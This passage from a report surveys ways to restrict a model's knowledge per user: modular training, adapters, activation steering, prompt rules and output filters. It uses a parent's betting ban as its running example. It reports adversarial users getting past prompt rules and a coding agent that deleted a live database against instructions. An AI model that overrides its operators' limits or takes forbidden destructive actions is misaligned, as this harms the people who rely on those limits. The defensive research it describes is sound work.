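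An employer that trains a model on its own records is acting as a developer, and it can likewise leave the salary file out of the training data. It knows which file to exclude, and it loses little useful knowledge because few other tasks depend on individual salaries. It also has to exclude any copies of the file.

Removal can also make a retrieval filter more effective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without certain specialist knowledge and let only trusted users search a database that contains it. In the invented school test, the model answered 60 of 200 questions about the barred betting site without retrieving anything. If the developer removed that knowledge and the retrieval filter blocked pages that explain it, most of those answers would disappear. Adults could still get them, but only through an unfiltered search.

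### One model and thousands of rules

Most downstream parties can't ask a developer to remove material from a model. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are tiny by commercial standards, took 128 high-end chips about five days, and all the project's training runs together cost $476,000. No developer would retrain a leading model because one school had added a website to its blocklist.

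Giving each school its own filtered model would be even less practical. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out that *N* different sets of permitted knowledge require *N* separately trained models, which is prohibitively expensive for the most advanced systems. If each school could choose which of ten subjects to bar, there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for vetted users, which might work for dangerous biology but gives a school only two choices. For finer control, the provider would need to be able to switch off parts of a model for particular users.

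Rules also change faster than models. If a school withdraws a novel in September, data filtering can't take effect until the developer trains another model. Unlearning is quicker, but someone has to prepare a forget set and test whether the process damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects. If the school reinstates the novel in January, the developer has to restore the model's knowledge of it. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that this would take relatively little data, but the school would still have to wait for a company that also serves millions of other customers.

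Many of those customers want material that the school bars. The pupil's maths teacher may want examples about odds, and pupils elsewhere may be writing essays on the withdrawn novel. Applying the strictest school's list to the shared model would overblock on a larger scale than any web filter could, and an administrator couldn't lift the restriction for one class or one afternoon.

Removing material from the shared model is easier to justify when very few users should get that material from it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of a new model's training data. A parent might welcome both filters, but the developer chose them for every user, and neither covers betting.

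## Giving each party a version of the model with different knowledge

A parent who bars betting advice and a counsellor who treats gambling addiction could use the same model if its knowledge of betting were stored in weights that the provider could switch off for the parent. Researchers have built small models that work this way, and some perform almost as well as models trained separately without the barred material. But the developer has to choose which categories of knowledge can be switched off before training. The tests have also mostly used office documents, medical records and hazardous science rather than anything a family or school would bar.

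### A core and its modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues propose, changes the layers of an ordinary language model. Each layer contains a large block of weights that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps a block like this as the core and adds smaller blocks beside it, called modules, one for each category that the developer may want to switch off. The output of the combined block is

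*h*_out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*_in),

where *h*_in is the input, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the block is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. To switch off betting for one household, the provider sets the betting module's *m* to 0 in every layer whenever that household asks a question.

This works only if the knowledge is in the module, so GRAM controls which weights each batch of training text can change:

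1. A batch of general text passes through the core and updates it. In a set share of these batches, a randomly chosen module is also on and is updated too, which teaches the core to work with or without modules.
2. A batch of betting text passes through the core and the betting module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only some of the time.
3. Any module that is off for a batch stays unchanged.

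The developer chooses how often betting text updates the core. If it never does, the separation is cleanest, but the core can't learn ordinary English from betting pages. If it always does, the core also learns about betting, so switching off the module removes less betting knowledge.

### How much knowledge remains

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, which compares each version with an ordinary model trained on everything:

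compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ all the training the ordinary model received.

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If a version with its betting module turned off predicts betting text as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for betting is 0.60. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for barred ones.

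The first test used 2 million artificial children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The models were tiny, with about 26 million weights. The table compares GRAM with separate models, each trained on the general stories and at most one of the four topics.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Barred topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
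| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 for barred topics was close to the 0.78 scored by models that had never trained on those topics. Predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing how children's stories go, so a model can score this high without having trained on aliens. Turning a module off does change the content. In one example, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien, and with the module off it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. A pupil whose betting module is off might likewise get a fluent answer with the wrong details rather than a refusal.

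The separation also held up fairly well when the researchers trained the models further on a small sample of the barred topics. GRAM's ratio rose to 0.86 and the filtered models' to 0.87. The ratio for a model that had unlearned the topics rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost back to its level before unlearning.

The ratios depended heavily on how often topic text updated the core. When it never did, the ratio was 0.88 for permitted topics and 0.69 for barred ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. In the main test, topic text updated the core 30% of the time.

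Roland and colleagues also increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20. The ratio for permitted topics stayed at about 0.9, while the ratio for barred ones ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose slightly with more topics. Web filters have many more than 20 categories, and story topics with clean labels are easier to separate than subjects on the web.

### Real subjects and larger models

The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It tested five combinations of permitted knowledge, called profiles: the core alone, and the core with each module in turn. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on both permitted and barred subjects. It cost a fifth as much to train, because it took one training run and filtering took five.

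The saving grows with the number of profiles. One GRAM model with ten modules could in principle supply all 1,024 combinations of ten subjects. Roland and colleagues partly tested this by switching on all four modules at once, which did not reduce GRAM's knowledge of virology. They also trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a finished model, on the same four subjects. The adapters did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time but got worse when all four were on.

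GRAM also did better when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the training text, which the filtered model and the adapters then treated as general. With every special subject barred, their compute ratio for those subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of the knowledge in unlabelled virology papers. Missing labels matter for betting, because nobody could label every betting page on the web. The test didn't add wrong labels, so it doesn't show what would happen if a classifier labelled maths textbooks as betting.

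The gap between permitted and barred knowledge widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with both GRAM and filtering. These tests permitted only virology, and the two largest sizes had one training run each. GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high at 5 billion weights, which the researchers attribute to changing the training method without adjusting the settings for it.

Commercial chatbots are far larger than the models tested and receive a great deal of further training in how to answer people. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether the models answered questions, so a school can't use a compute ratio to work out how many of its pupils' betting questions would get answered.

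### Adapters for different sources and users

Modules built around subjects suit the parent's content rule better than the school's source rule. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) fits the school's rule more closely. It uses a separate adapter trained on pages from each of 21 websites, including Wired, the Daily Mail and the travel company Booking.com. For each question, the system considers only the adapters the user is allowed to use and finds the one whose training pages are most similar to the question.

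To test this, the researchers gave models the first half of a page and measured their perplexity on the second half. Across the four models tested, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 with the right site's adapter and rose to between 15.2 and 68.0 without it, so the models had lost much of their ability to continue the barred site's pages. But the underlying models had already trained on large amounts of other text, which may have included the same pages or copies of them, and switching off an adapter doesn't remove what they learned from that text.

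The system also picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, and combining adapters worked badly. For Llama 2, perplexity was 2.4 with the single best match and 19.5 with an average of the best two, which is worse than the 15.2 it scored without access to the right adapter. A later method, *Locket* (2025), which locks features of a model for users who haven't paid for them, cites evidence that about eight adapters can be merged with at most a 15% loss of usefulness. A user entitled to material from hundreds of sites would need far more adapters.

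*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea during the original training by reserving removable weights for each source. Roland and colleagues note that this method isolates many individual facts, while GRAM isolates a few broad subjects, but that it has been shown to do so at only one model size. A similar method might eventually suit a rule about one website, provided other sites' copies of the same facts didn't end up elsewhere in the model.

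An employer could instead train a sub-model for each permission, an approach called Permissioned LLMs. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such sub-models with a single model trained on everything. The sub-models' accuracy was 2.5 to 12 points lower on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one general and one about hazardous science, depending on the model and question set. They were testing a rival method of their own, so they may not have got the best possible results from the sub-models. They also object that the number of sub-models becomes unmanageable as permissions get more complicated.

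Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, select adapters by key rather than by subject. Their system, LOCKET (unrelated to the paid-features method of the same name), has one adapter trained on the organisation's original documents and another trained on copies with personal details masked. A valid key at the start of the prompt selects the first adapter, and a wrong or missing key selects the second. The router reads only the part of the prompt where the key belongs, so nothing the user types afterwards can change the selection. Anyone with a stolen key gets full access until the organisation replaces it.

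In one test on European court cases, an attacker tried to identify a missing name from 50 candidates, where guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The attacker succeeded 23% to 66% of the time with the key, depending on the model, and 5% to 12% without it. The rate without the key was much lower but still well above guessing, perhaps because the surrounding text gave clues. The key also controls only which adapter answers, so if someone forgets to mask a salary in the second set of documents, everyone can get it.

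### Combining two models so that neither reveals its secrets

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides an organisation's restricted documents between two models instead of separating them from a common core. Both models estimate the probability of each possible next word, and DOMBA favours words with a high probability in both. A secret found in only one model's documents therefore rarely appears in the answer.

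For each word, DOMBA first divides the probability by the model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all possible words. In its stricter version, it takes the smaller of the two results and then rescales them all to add up to 1:

*p*(word) ∝ min(*p*₁(word)/*g*₁, *p*₂(word)/*g*₂),

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two typical probabilities. Suppose the next word has to be one of 1,000 salary figures. The model trained on the salary file gives the correct figure a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among the rest. The other model has no idea and gives each figure 0.1%. An ordinary average would give the correct figure a probability of about 45%, but DOMBA gives it about 0.1%.

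A personnel officer, who is allowed to know the figure, gets a version in which the second model was also trained on the salary file. With both models trained on that file, the answer can include the figure.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on film reviews and recipes, treating each film or type of dish as a separate permission. For permitted recipes, DOMBA's perplexity was 16.9, compared with 15.6 for one model trained on everything and 27.9 for separate models trained on one type of dish each. The researchers also measured how well an attacker could tell restricted ingredients from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.81 against the model trained on everything and 0.54 against DOMBA. The protection was less complete on film reviews, where the attack scored 0.83 against the model trained on everything and 0.62 against DOMBA. The researchers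 chose an underlying model from 2018, with only 117 million weights, so that it wouldn't already contain information about the films.

The same secret must not appear in both halves. If an email in one half quotes three rows of the salary file in the other, both models learn those rows and DOMBA lets them through. The method is therefore useless for the parent's rule, since any two halves of the web both contain plenty of betting advice.

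### Changing the model's activations

Two other methods leave the model's knowledge in place but change how the model uses it for each user. They modify activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. The provider prepares the changes in advance and applies them while the model writes, so these methods fall between training and prompting.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, gave models the same questions with different permission instructions and compared the activations. Most of the difference was confined to a few directions. In a Llama model with 4,096 activations at each layer, 17 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a correction for each permission within a small set of such directions. It changes the activations *h* to

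*h* + *αR*ᵀ(*Wz* + *b* − *z*), with *z* = *Rh*.

*R* selects the relevant directions, *W* and *b* define the correction for one permission, and *α* sets the correction's strength. Restricted details get through if *α* is too low, and the answers also lose permitted details if it is too high.

This could help when a user is allowed to see only part of a record, such as a receptionist who needs a patient's appointment time but not the diagnosis. Sun and colleagues tested four hospital roles, each with four levels of access. The table shows the percentage of answers that leaked restricted information and an F1 score for how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted facts.

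| Method | Llama leakage | Llama F1 | Qwen leakage | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

The 97% in the first row comes from models that had the restricted details in their context and no instruction to withhold them, so it is not a fair measure of what prompts can do. The second row is the better comparison, and in it PERMIT's advantage was much larger for Qwen than for Llama. When users tried to get around the rules on Llama, leakage was 14% with a prompt and 1% with PERMIT. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to ordinary access control.

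*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, called AAAC, that needs no training. It averages the activations from sample questions for each permission to get an "anchor". If a new question's activations are close to the user's anchor, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system shifts them towards the user's anchor and away from the anchors for permissions the user lacks. The researchers set the distance at which this shifting begins so that about 5% of permitted questions would exceed it, which makes some interference with legitimate questions part of the design.

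In tests on 11,000 questions for five company departments, AAAC reportedly cut violations by up to 86.5%. Violations were already rare, at 2.5% to 4.7% with a shared prompt that contained no department rules, and AAAC reduced them to between 0.5% and 0.9%. The measure counts restricted terms, so it could miss a secret expressed in different words. The result is stronger for deliberate attempts to get around the rules, which succeeded 28% to 31% of the time with rules in the prompt and 8% to 10% with AAAC.

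### The cost of another role

These methods differ most in the work they need when an organisation adds a role or a category.

| Method | Work to add one | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | None for a new combination of modules; new training for a new category | Runs each module that is on |
| AdapterSwap | Train an adapter, under 0.1% of the model's size | Finds the best adapter |
| LOCKET | Train an adapter and adjust the part that reads keys | Under 4% more time |
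| DOMBA | Train one of the two models on the role's documents | Runs two models |
| PERMIT | Train a correction on examples of permitted answers | 0.01 to 0.14 seconds |
| AAAC | Average the activations from sample questions | 10% to 25% more time |

With GRAM, switching off an existing module for a school takes very little work, but adding a new one takes a great deal. People with no restrictions need every module on, so they have to run a larger model. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had about 49 million weights, so four add about a quarter to the model's size and 20 would more than double it. Modules can be much smaller, as they were in Roland and colleagues' test with missing labels.

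The other methods make it easier to add a role, but someone still has to supply documents or examples for it. An employer can take these from the personnel office's files. A parent who objects to betting has no such files and no access to the model's activations, so the provider would have to do the work.

### Switching off betting for one household

Suppose a provider has labelled betting text before training and assigned it a GRAM module. The provider switches the module off for a child's account and leaves it on for a counsellor's. The child asks how betting odds work and which bets pay best.

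The core has learned percentages and general statistics from other text, so it can still explain odds and the bookmaker's margin, which the parent's rule permits. It has probably learned less about particular kinds of bet and the strategies that tipsters recommend, and its answers may include made-up ones.

Like a model trained on filtered data, such a version may still recommend a bet, especially if the assistant retrieves a page of tips. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate a barred ability from permitted ones when they overlap heavily.

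If the provider didn't separate betting before training, there is no betting module to switch off, and the parent would have to wait for a new model or rely on another kind of control. Even with a module, every household gets the same definition of betting, so a parent who objects to sports betting but not to the lottery can't block only sports betting. Roland and colleagues found that a module can be partly on, with its subject knowledge rising smoothly as its weight goes from 0 to 1, but changing the weight doesn't separate sports betting from the lottery.

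GRAM would also take significant effort to put into a commercial product, and Roland and colleagues say that leading developers may prefer to avoid the complexity. A developer that does adopt GRAM will probably start with a subject like virology, where one definition and one list of trusted users could serve everyone, before building modules for material that some parents don't want their children to read.

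## Writing the rules into the prompt

A parent who can't wait for a model with a betting module can have a rule written into the prompt, where it takes effect with the next question. This takes almost no effort and works for any rule that can be put into words, but the same model has to answer the question and apply the rule. In tests that counted clear violations, models given a single rule seldom broke it when a user plainly asked them to. They did much worse when only part of a request was permitted or the user kept pushing.

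### How a rule becomes part of the context

Suppose a parent opens the settings of a homework assistant and types "no betting advice". Each time the child asks a question, the assistant's software might do the following:

1. Look up which rules apply to the child's account.
2. Copy their wording into the system prompt, next to the description of the assistant's job.
3. Add the conversation and any retrieved passages, with markers that record where each part came from.
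4. Send the whole text to the model.

The words "no betting advice" affect the answer as everything else in the context does, by changing the probability of each next word. This usually makes betting advice much less likely but not impossible, because the model doesn't run the rule the way a computer runs a program. The instruction to answer only from supplied passages works the same way, which is why products differ so much in how well they follow it.

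A rule in plain words can draw distinctions that no web filter's categories could. For example, it can allow an essay on why the school withdrew a novel but not a summary of the novel's explicit scenes. A school can also change its rules immediately by adding a line such as "Until 3 p.m. today, class 9B may use football odds in probability exercises," which is too small a change to justify retraining a model. Because the software assembles a separate prompt for each account, a child and an addiction counsellor can use the same model under different rules.

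### Whose instructions come first

The child can also give the assistant instructions, and may ask it to drop the parent's rule. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by who gave them. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a method that trains a model on conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked ones.

OpenAI ranks instructions by source in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers (the people who build applications on its models), and then those of users. In an earlier post, OpenAI explained that most of the Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override within OpenAI's limits. The company wants models to follow this order even when some people dislike the result. According to OpenAI's *Our approach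 to the Model Spec*, a model that chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but kept the ranking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". A school's ban on betting tips should therefore still outrank a pupil's request for one, if the ban is in the developer's part of the prompt. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*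 adds that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation, so the model also has to fill any gaps in the school's wording.

The ranking has no separate place for parents. A school that builds its own assistant counts as a developer, but a parent who types a rule into the child's ordinary chat is only a user, like the child, so the child can withdraw the rule. A prefix like "@study" in ChatGPT for Teens is no more binding, because the child can delete it. To give the rule priority, the parent needs the provider or the maker of the app to put it in a higher-ranked part of the prompt. OpenAI has added principles for users under 18 to the Spec since October 2025, but these are the company's general rules for teenagers and don't cover what a particular parent forbids.

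Models also don't follow the ranking reliably. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which current models did not respect the ranking when system and user instructions conflicted.

### "Pretty Please"

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts policies from strict to fuzzy by how precisely they are defined, and enforcement from hard to soft by how dependable it is. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones rely on a model's judgement and can fail. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for asking a model to follow a rule with nothing else to back it up.

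The table applies this scheme to the employer's salary file and the parent's ban on betting advice.

| | Strict rule: keep the salary file from engineers | Fuzzy rule: no betting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard enforcement | Permission check before retrieval | None available |
| Soft enforcement | "Please don't reveal salaries" in the prompt | An instruction in the prompt, or a model trained to spot betting advice |

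Baracaldo mainly criticizes cases in the lower left cell, where someone uses a prompt although a hard mechanism exists. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. An access control that denied the agent permission to delete would have stopped it regardless of the prompt. Failures can also happen without a hostile user. Baracaldo cites a study in which agents ran into simulated errors, such as a missing file, and 64.7% of the affected runs led to dangerous actions.

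This advice is sound for the salary file and for the school's ban on one website, because software can filter both at retrieval. It helps the parent less. Baracaldo accepts that some rules are fuzzy, such as a rule against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). No deterministic mechanism can enforce such a rule, and Baracaldo calls soft enforcement "the best that can be done". The same goes for betting advice, so it is reasonable for the parent to put the rule in the prompt, but a mistake to rely on the prompt alone. Baracaldo counts a model and its instructions as a single layer of protection, however well the developer has trained the model, and recommends further safeguards outside it.

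### One rule at a time

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well rules in the system prompt work. Its test, PBSuite, has 300 sets of rules for invented business uses in 30 industries. An online learning company might, for instance, forbid its assistant to edit pupils' essays. The researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone and tested six models on them, with another model as the judge.

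The first two columns of figures show the percentage of answers to a single plain request that clearly broke the rule. The last column shows the percentage of rules that an automated adversary got the model to break within five attempts of up to seven turns each.

| Model | Rule not in prompt | Rule in prompt | Rule in prompt, persistent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.2 | 25.1 |
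| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 1.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 3.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0 | 1.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 | 1.8 | 84.4 |

Adding the rule cut clear violations by 69% to 98%, a large reduction for a few lines of text. Counting borderline cases as violations would raise the rates with the rule in place to between 1.2% and 12.4%. Asking a few permitted questions before the prohibited one made little difference, except with Llama 3.1 8B, whose violation rate doubled to 7.9%. Repeated attempts to get a prohibited answer mattered far more. A child is less systematic than an automated adversary but can make more than five attempts.

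Varshney and colleagues connect the OpenAI models' better results to their training in ranking instructions. All six models are now old, and the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between one request and many. In the hospital test of PERMIT, some models also followed rules in the system prompt much better than others.

PBSuite scored only prohibitions, so a model that refused every question would have got a perfect score. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models answer permitted questions. They invented eight organisations, including a tutoring company that bars gambling content, and wrote system prompts listing what each assistant could and couldn't discuss. The 5,920 test requests were either permitted or prohibited, and either plain or tricky. A tricky permitted request resembles a prohibited one.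 For example, a user whose colleague has collapsed with chest pain asks a healthcare company's assistant for the cardiac unit's phone number. The assistant may give the number but may not diagnose anyone. A tricky prohibited request disguises what the user wants.

Needless refusals were rare with the prompt alone. Depending on the model, the assistants correctly handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plain permitted requests and 80% to 97% of tricky ones. They correctly handled only 13% to 40% of plain prohibited requests and 3% to 20% of disguised ones. (The paper's abstract gives the 13–40% range for adversarial requests, but its results give it for plain ones.) For the tutoring company, whose prohibitions cover much more than gambling, the range for plain prohibited requests was 27% to 55%.

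Much of the apparent conflict between these results and PBSuite's, where models almost never broke a rule on a plain request, probably comes from the scoring. PBSuite counts a failure when the answer clearly breaks the rule, whereas Choi and colleagues count a success only when the model explicitly refuses and also breaks no rule. If a pupil asks which bets pay best and the assistant replies with an exercise on the bookmaker's margin, it has given no advice but hasn't refused either, so it could pass under PBSuite's scoring and fail under Choi and colleagues'. Their sample system prompt even includes an instruction to "politely redirect" users who raise prohibited topics. Their figures therefore don't show that 60% to 87% of plain prohibited requests led to leakage. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

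Some of the failures were leaks, though. For 61% to 65% of the disguised requests that commercial models handled wrongly, the model first refused and then supplied the prohibited material anyway.

The researchers tried three ways to improve on the basic prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests Claude Sonnet 4 handled correctly with each.

| Method | Permitted, plain | Permitted, tricky | Prohibited, plain | Prohibited, disguised |
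|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Firmer instruction to refuse | 99.0 | 92.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Eight worked examples | 98.1 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Separate model screens the request | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |

Telling the model more firmly to refuse had almost no effect. Examples helped with disguised requests but made the model worse at tricky permitted ones. The separate screening model caught nearly all the plain prohibited requests, but it overblocked so severely that only 37% of the tricky permitted requests got a proper answer. Such a screen would stop questions like a pupil's probability exercise about a bookmaker.

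Training is more promising. Choi and colleagues trained adapters on seven of the organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telephone company. The share of disguised prohibited requests handled correctly rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%, and the model still answered most permitted requests properly. If the improvement carries over to other organisations, a developer could train models to follow a school's rules better without knowing those rules.

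### Requests that fall under several rules

The pupil's question about odds is partly permitted and partly prohibited. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test called COPAL for requests like this. They followed PBSuite's method to generate 30 imaginary companies with 882 rules between them, and put each company's full list of rules in the system prompt. They wrote 900 requests to which two or more rules apply. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the assistant may give nutrition facts but not personal medical advice.

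Each request comes with a "handling contract" that lists what the answer must include, *R*, and what it must avoid, *F*. If *H* stands for what the answer actually does, it is correct only when

*R* ⊆ *H* and *F* ∩ *H* = ∅.

For the pupil's question, *R* would contain an explanation of odds and *F* a recommendation to bet. Refusing the whole question fails the first condition, and recommending a bet fails the second.

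Nine models got 33.1% of the requests wrong on average, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Liu and colleagues split the combined requests into questions that each involved one rule, error rates for the five models they compared fell to between 2.4% and 4.2%. Models had trouble when one rule called for an answer and another limited it. The number of rules wasn't the problem, since requests that involved several unrelated rules had an error rate of only 1.3%. On the requests most like the pupil's, where the assistant should answer one part and omit another, error rates were between 13.2% and 46.4%.

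The 33.1% error rate combines leaks and needless refusals. It is also not an everyday rate, because the researchers designed the requests to lead models to satisfy one rule and miss another. Two of the models made errors on 4% to 11% of requests written in simpler ways, compared with 32% of COPAL's. However, the automatic judge was lenient. In a check against 200 human verdicts, it missed 30.4% of the errors and wrongly marked 4.7% of the correct answers as errors. If those rates held throughout, the true error rate *e* would satisfy 0.331 = 0.696*e* + 0.047(1 − *e*), which gives about 44%.

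The same paper's audit of 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbots is a better guide to ordinary use. People labelled the answers, and 47.6% of the exchanges involved more than one policy. The chatbots got 29.0% of those wrong, compared with 9.4% of the exchanges that involved a single policy. Customers asked these awkward questions unintentionally, because what they wanted done fell under two policies. Schoolwork probably produces many such questions too, because pupils don't split a question about football, money and probability to match the school's policies.

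### Keeping out words

Banning a list of words avoids having to judge what counts as betting advice. The rule becomes strict, since any program can check whether an answer contains "bookmaker". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization*, tried to enforce such lists by adding a computed string of text to the end of every prompt. Their method is meant for groups whose restrictions are too specific, or change too often, to justify training a model.

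The method starts with a plain request to exclude the listed words. A program then repeatedly swaps parts of that text for others, looking for the version with the lowest total loss,

*L* = *L*_words + *L*_quality + *L*_meaning.

The first term is high when the model is likely to produce a banned word, the second when the answer departs from what the model would normally write, and the third when the answer strays from the question. The search takes about 7 to 30 minutes on a high-end chip and requires access to a model's inner workings, so a parent couldn't do it at home. Once someone has computed the string, anyone can paste it into a prompt.

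The benchmark has 400 prompts and 80 terms, such as company names, fast foods and extreme sports. Each trial used only three to nine of the terms, with two test prompts for each, so the smallest trials had six prompts. The researchers tested five small models. On average, a plain instruction at the end of the prompt kept all the banned terms out of 35% to 70% of answers, depending on the model, and the computed string kept them out of 44% to 80%. The answers from the model that reached 80% had become nearly useless, with their quality score falling from 0.44 out of 1 with no restriction to 0.12. For Llama 3.1 8B, quality fell from 0.67 to 0.49, and more than half of the answers still contained a banned term.

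Anyone who controls how the model generates text can do better by setting the probability of each banned term's first token to zero, so that the term can't appear. In Li and colleagues' test, this lowered quality further, to 0.31 compared with 0.54 for the computed string, perhaps partly because it also blocks other words that begin with the same token. It is still the kind of hard mechanism that Baracaldo recommends for a strict rule.

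Even a perfectly enforced word list wouldn't give the parent what they want. Li and colleagues' example of a good result replaces the name Apple with "a major player in the technology sector". That may suit a publisher who wants to keep a company anonymous, but the text is still about Apple, and many readers could guess that. Similarly, an assistant that can't write "bet", "odds" or "bookmaker" can still tell a child to put ten pounds on the home team, but it can't explain the odds of rolling a six. Both problems arise because forbidden advice can be given without the listed words, and those words also have uses the parent permits.

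### Two wordings of the betting rule

The parent therefore needs to describe the subject, and the wording matters. Choi and colleagues point to earlier studies in which small changes to a prompt significantly altered how well models complied. Suppose the parent first writes:

"Keep anything about gambling appropriate for a child."

The child asks, "How do betting odds work, and which bets pay best?" One model might refuse the whole question, another might answer all of it with a warning about addiction, and the same model might do either on different days. Each could claim to have followed the rule, since the parent never said what "appropriate" means. Now suppose the parent writes:

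"You may explain odds, probability and the bookmaker's margin, and say that people who bet usually lose money. Don't recommend a bet, a betting site or a betting strategy. If a question asks for both, answer the permitted part and say that you can't help with the rest."

This works like one of COPAL's handling contracts. The assistant should explain odds and the bookmaker's margin, say that the margin makes bets lose money on average, and decline to pick a bet. The parent can check the answer against this rule, which was hardly possible with the first version.

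COPAL gives some indirect evidence that explicit wording helps. Its automatic judge agreed with people 80.5% of the time when it received a contract for each request, compared with 56.5% when it had to work out the right response from the company's full list of rules. The test covered judging answers rather than writing them, but an assistant also has to work out the right response before it replies.

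The second wording is clearer but not strict in Baracaldo's sense, because no simple program can recognise a recommendation. If the child asks whether Saturday's away team is underpriced, the model has to classify "yes" as a lesson in probability or a tip. The parent could add a sentence about predictions, but the child might then ask for an essay on how professional gamblers choose their bets, which the new sentence may not cover.

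## Filtering the finished answer

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can stop betting advice that gets past the instructions in the prompt. But because most answers in a school or office are harmless, even a fairly accurate filter can block more permitted answers than restricted ones.

### Four ways to inspect an answer

The simplest filter looks for listed words or patterns, such as a pound sign followed by five digits, and either removes each match or withholds the whole answer. In the studies of leaked personal details that Liu and colleagues reviewed in their survey of RAG protection, researchers typically paired a filter like this with a model that screens questions for attempts to extract data. A pattern filter is fast and predictable, but it can't distinguish a salary from the price of a van.

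Another kind compares the answer with the documents it protects:

1. Store every sequence of eight consecutive words in the protected documents.
2. Look up each eight-word sequence in the answer.
3. Remove any that match, and show the rest.

Suppose the salary file contains the sentence "The senior engineer on the platform team earns £71,400 a year." Its 11 words form four eight-word sequences, and the filter removes any of these that appear in an answer. It may also remove harmless text, because a standard sentence about notice periods could appear in both the salary file and the staff handbook.

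A trained classifier detects meaning rather than exact wording. Like the classifiers that filter training data, it learns from labelled examples, often thousands, and gives each text a score. The provider blocks every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Customers can't always compare thresholds for themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models come with some built-in safeguards, such as input and output filters, but that some commercial services don't give developers the scores.

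OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers the rule from labeled examples without being given the rule itself, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. This is practical for a category like pornography, which many customers want to block, but a parent who wants to block answers about betting won't label thousands of them.

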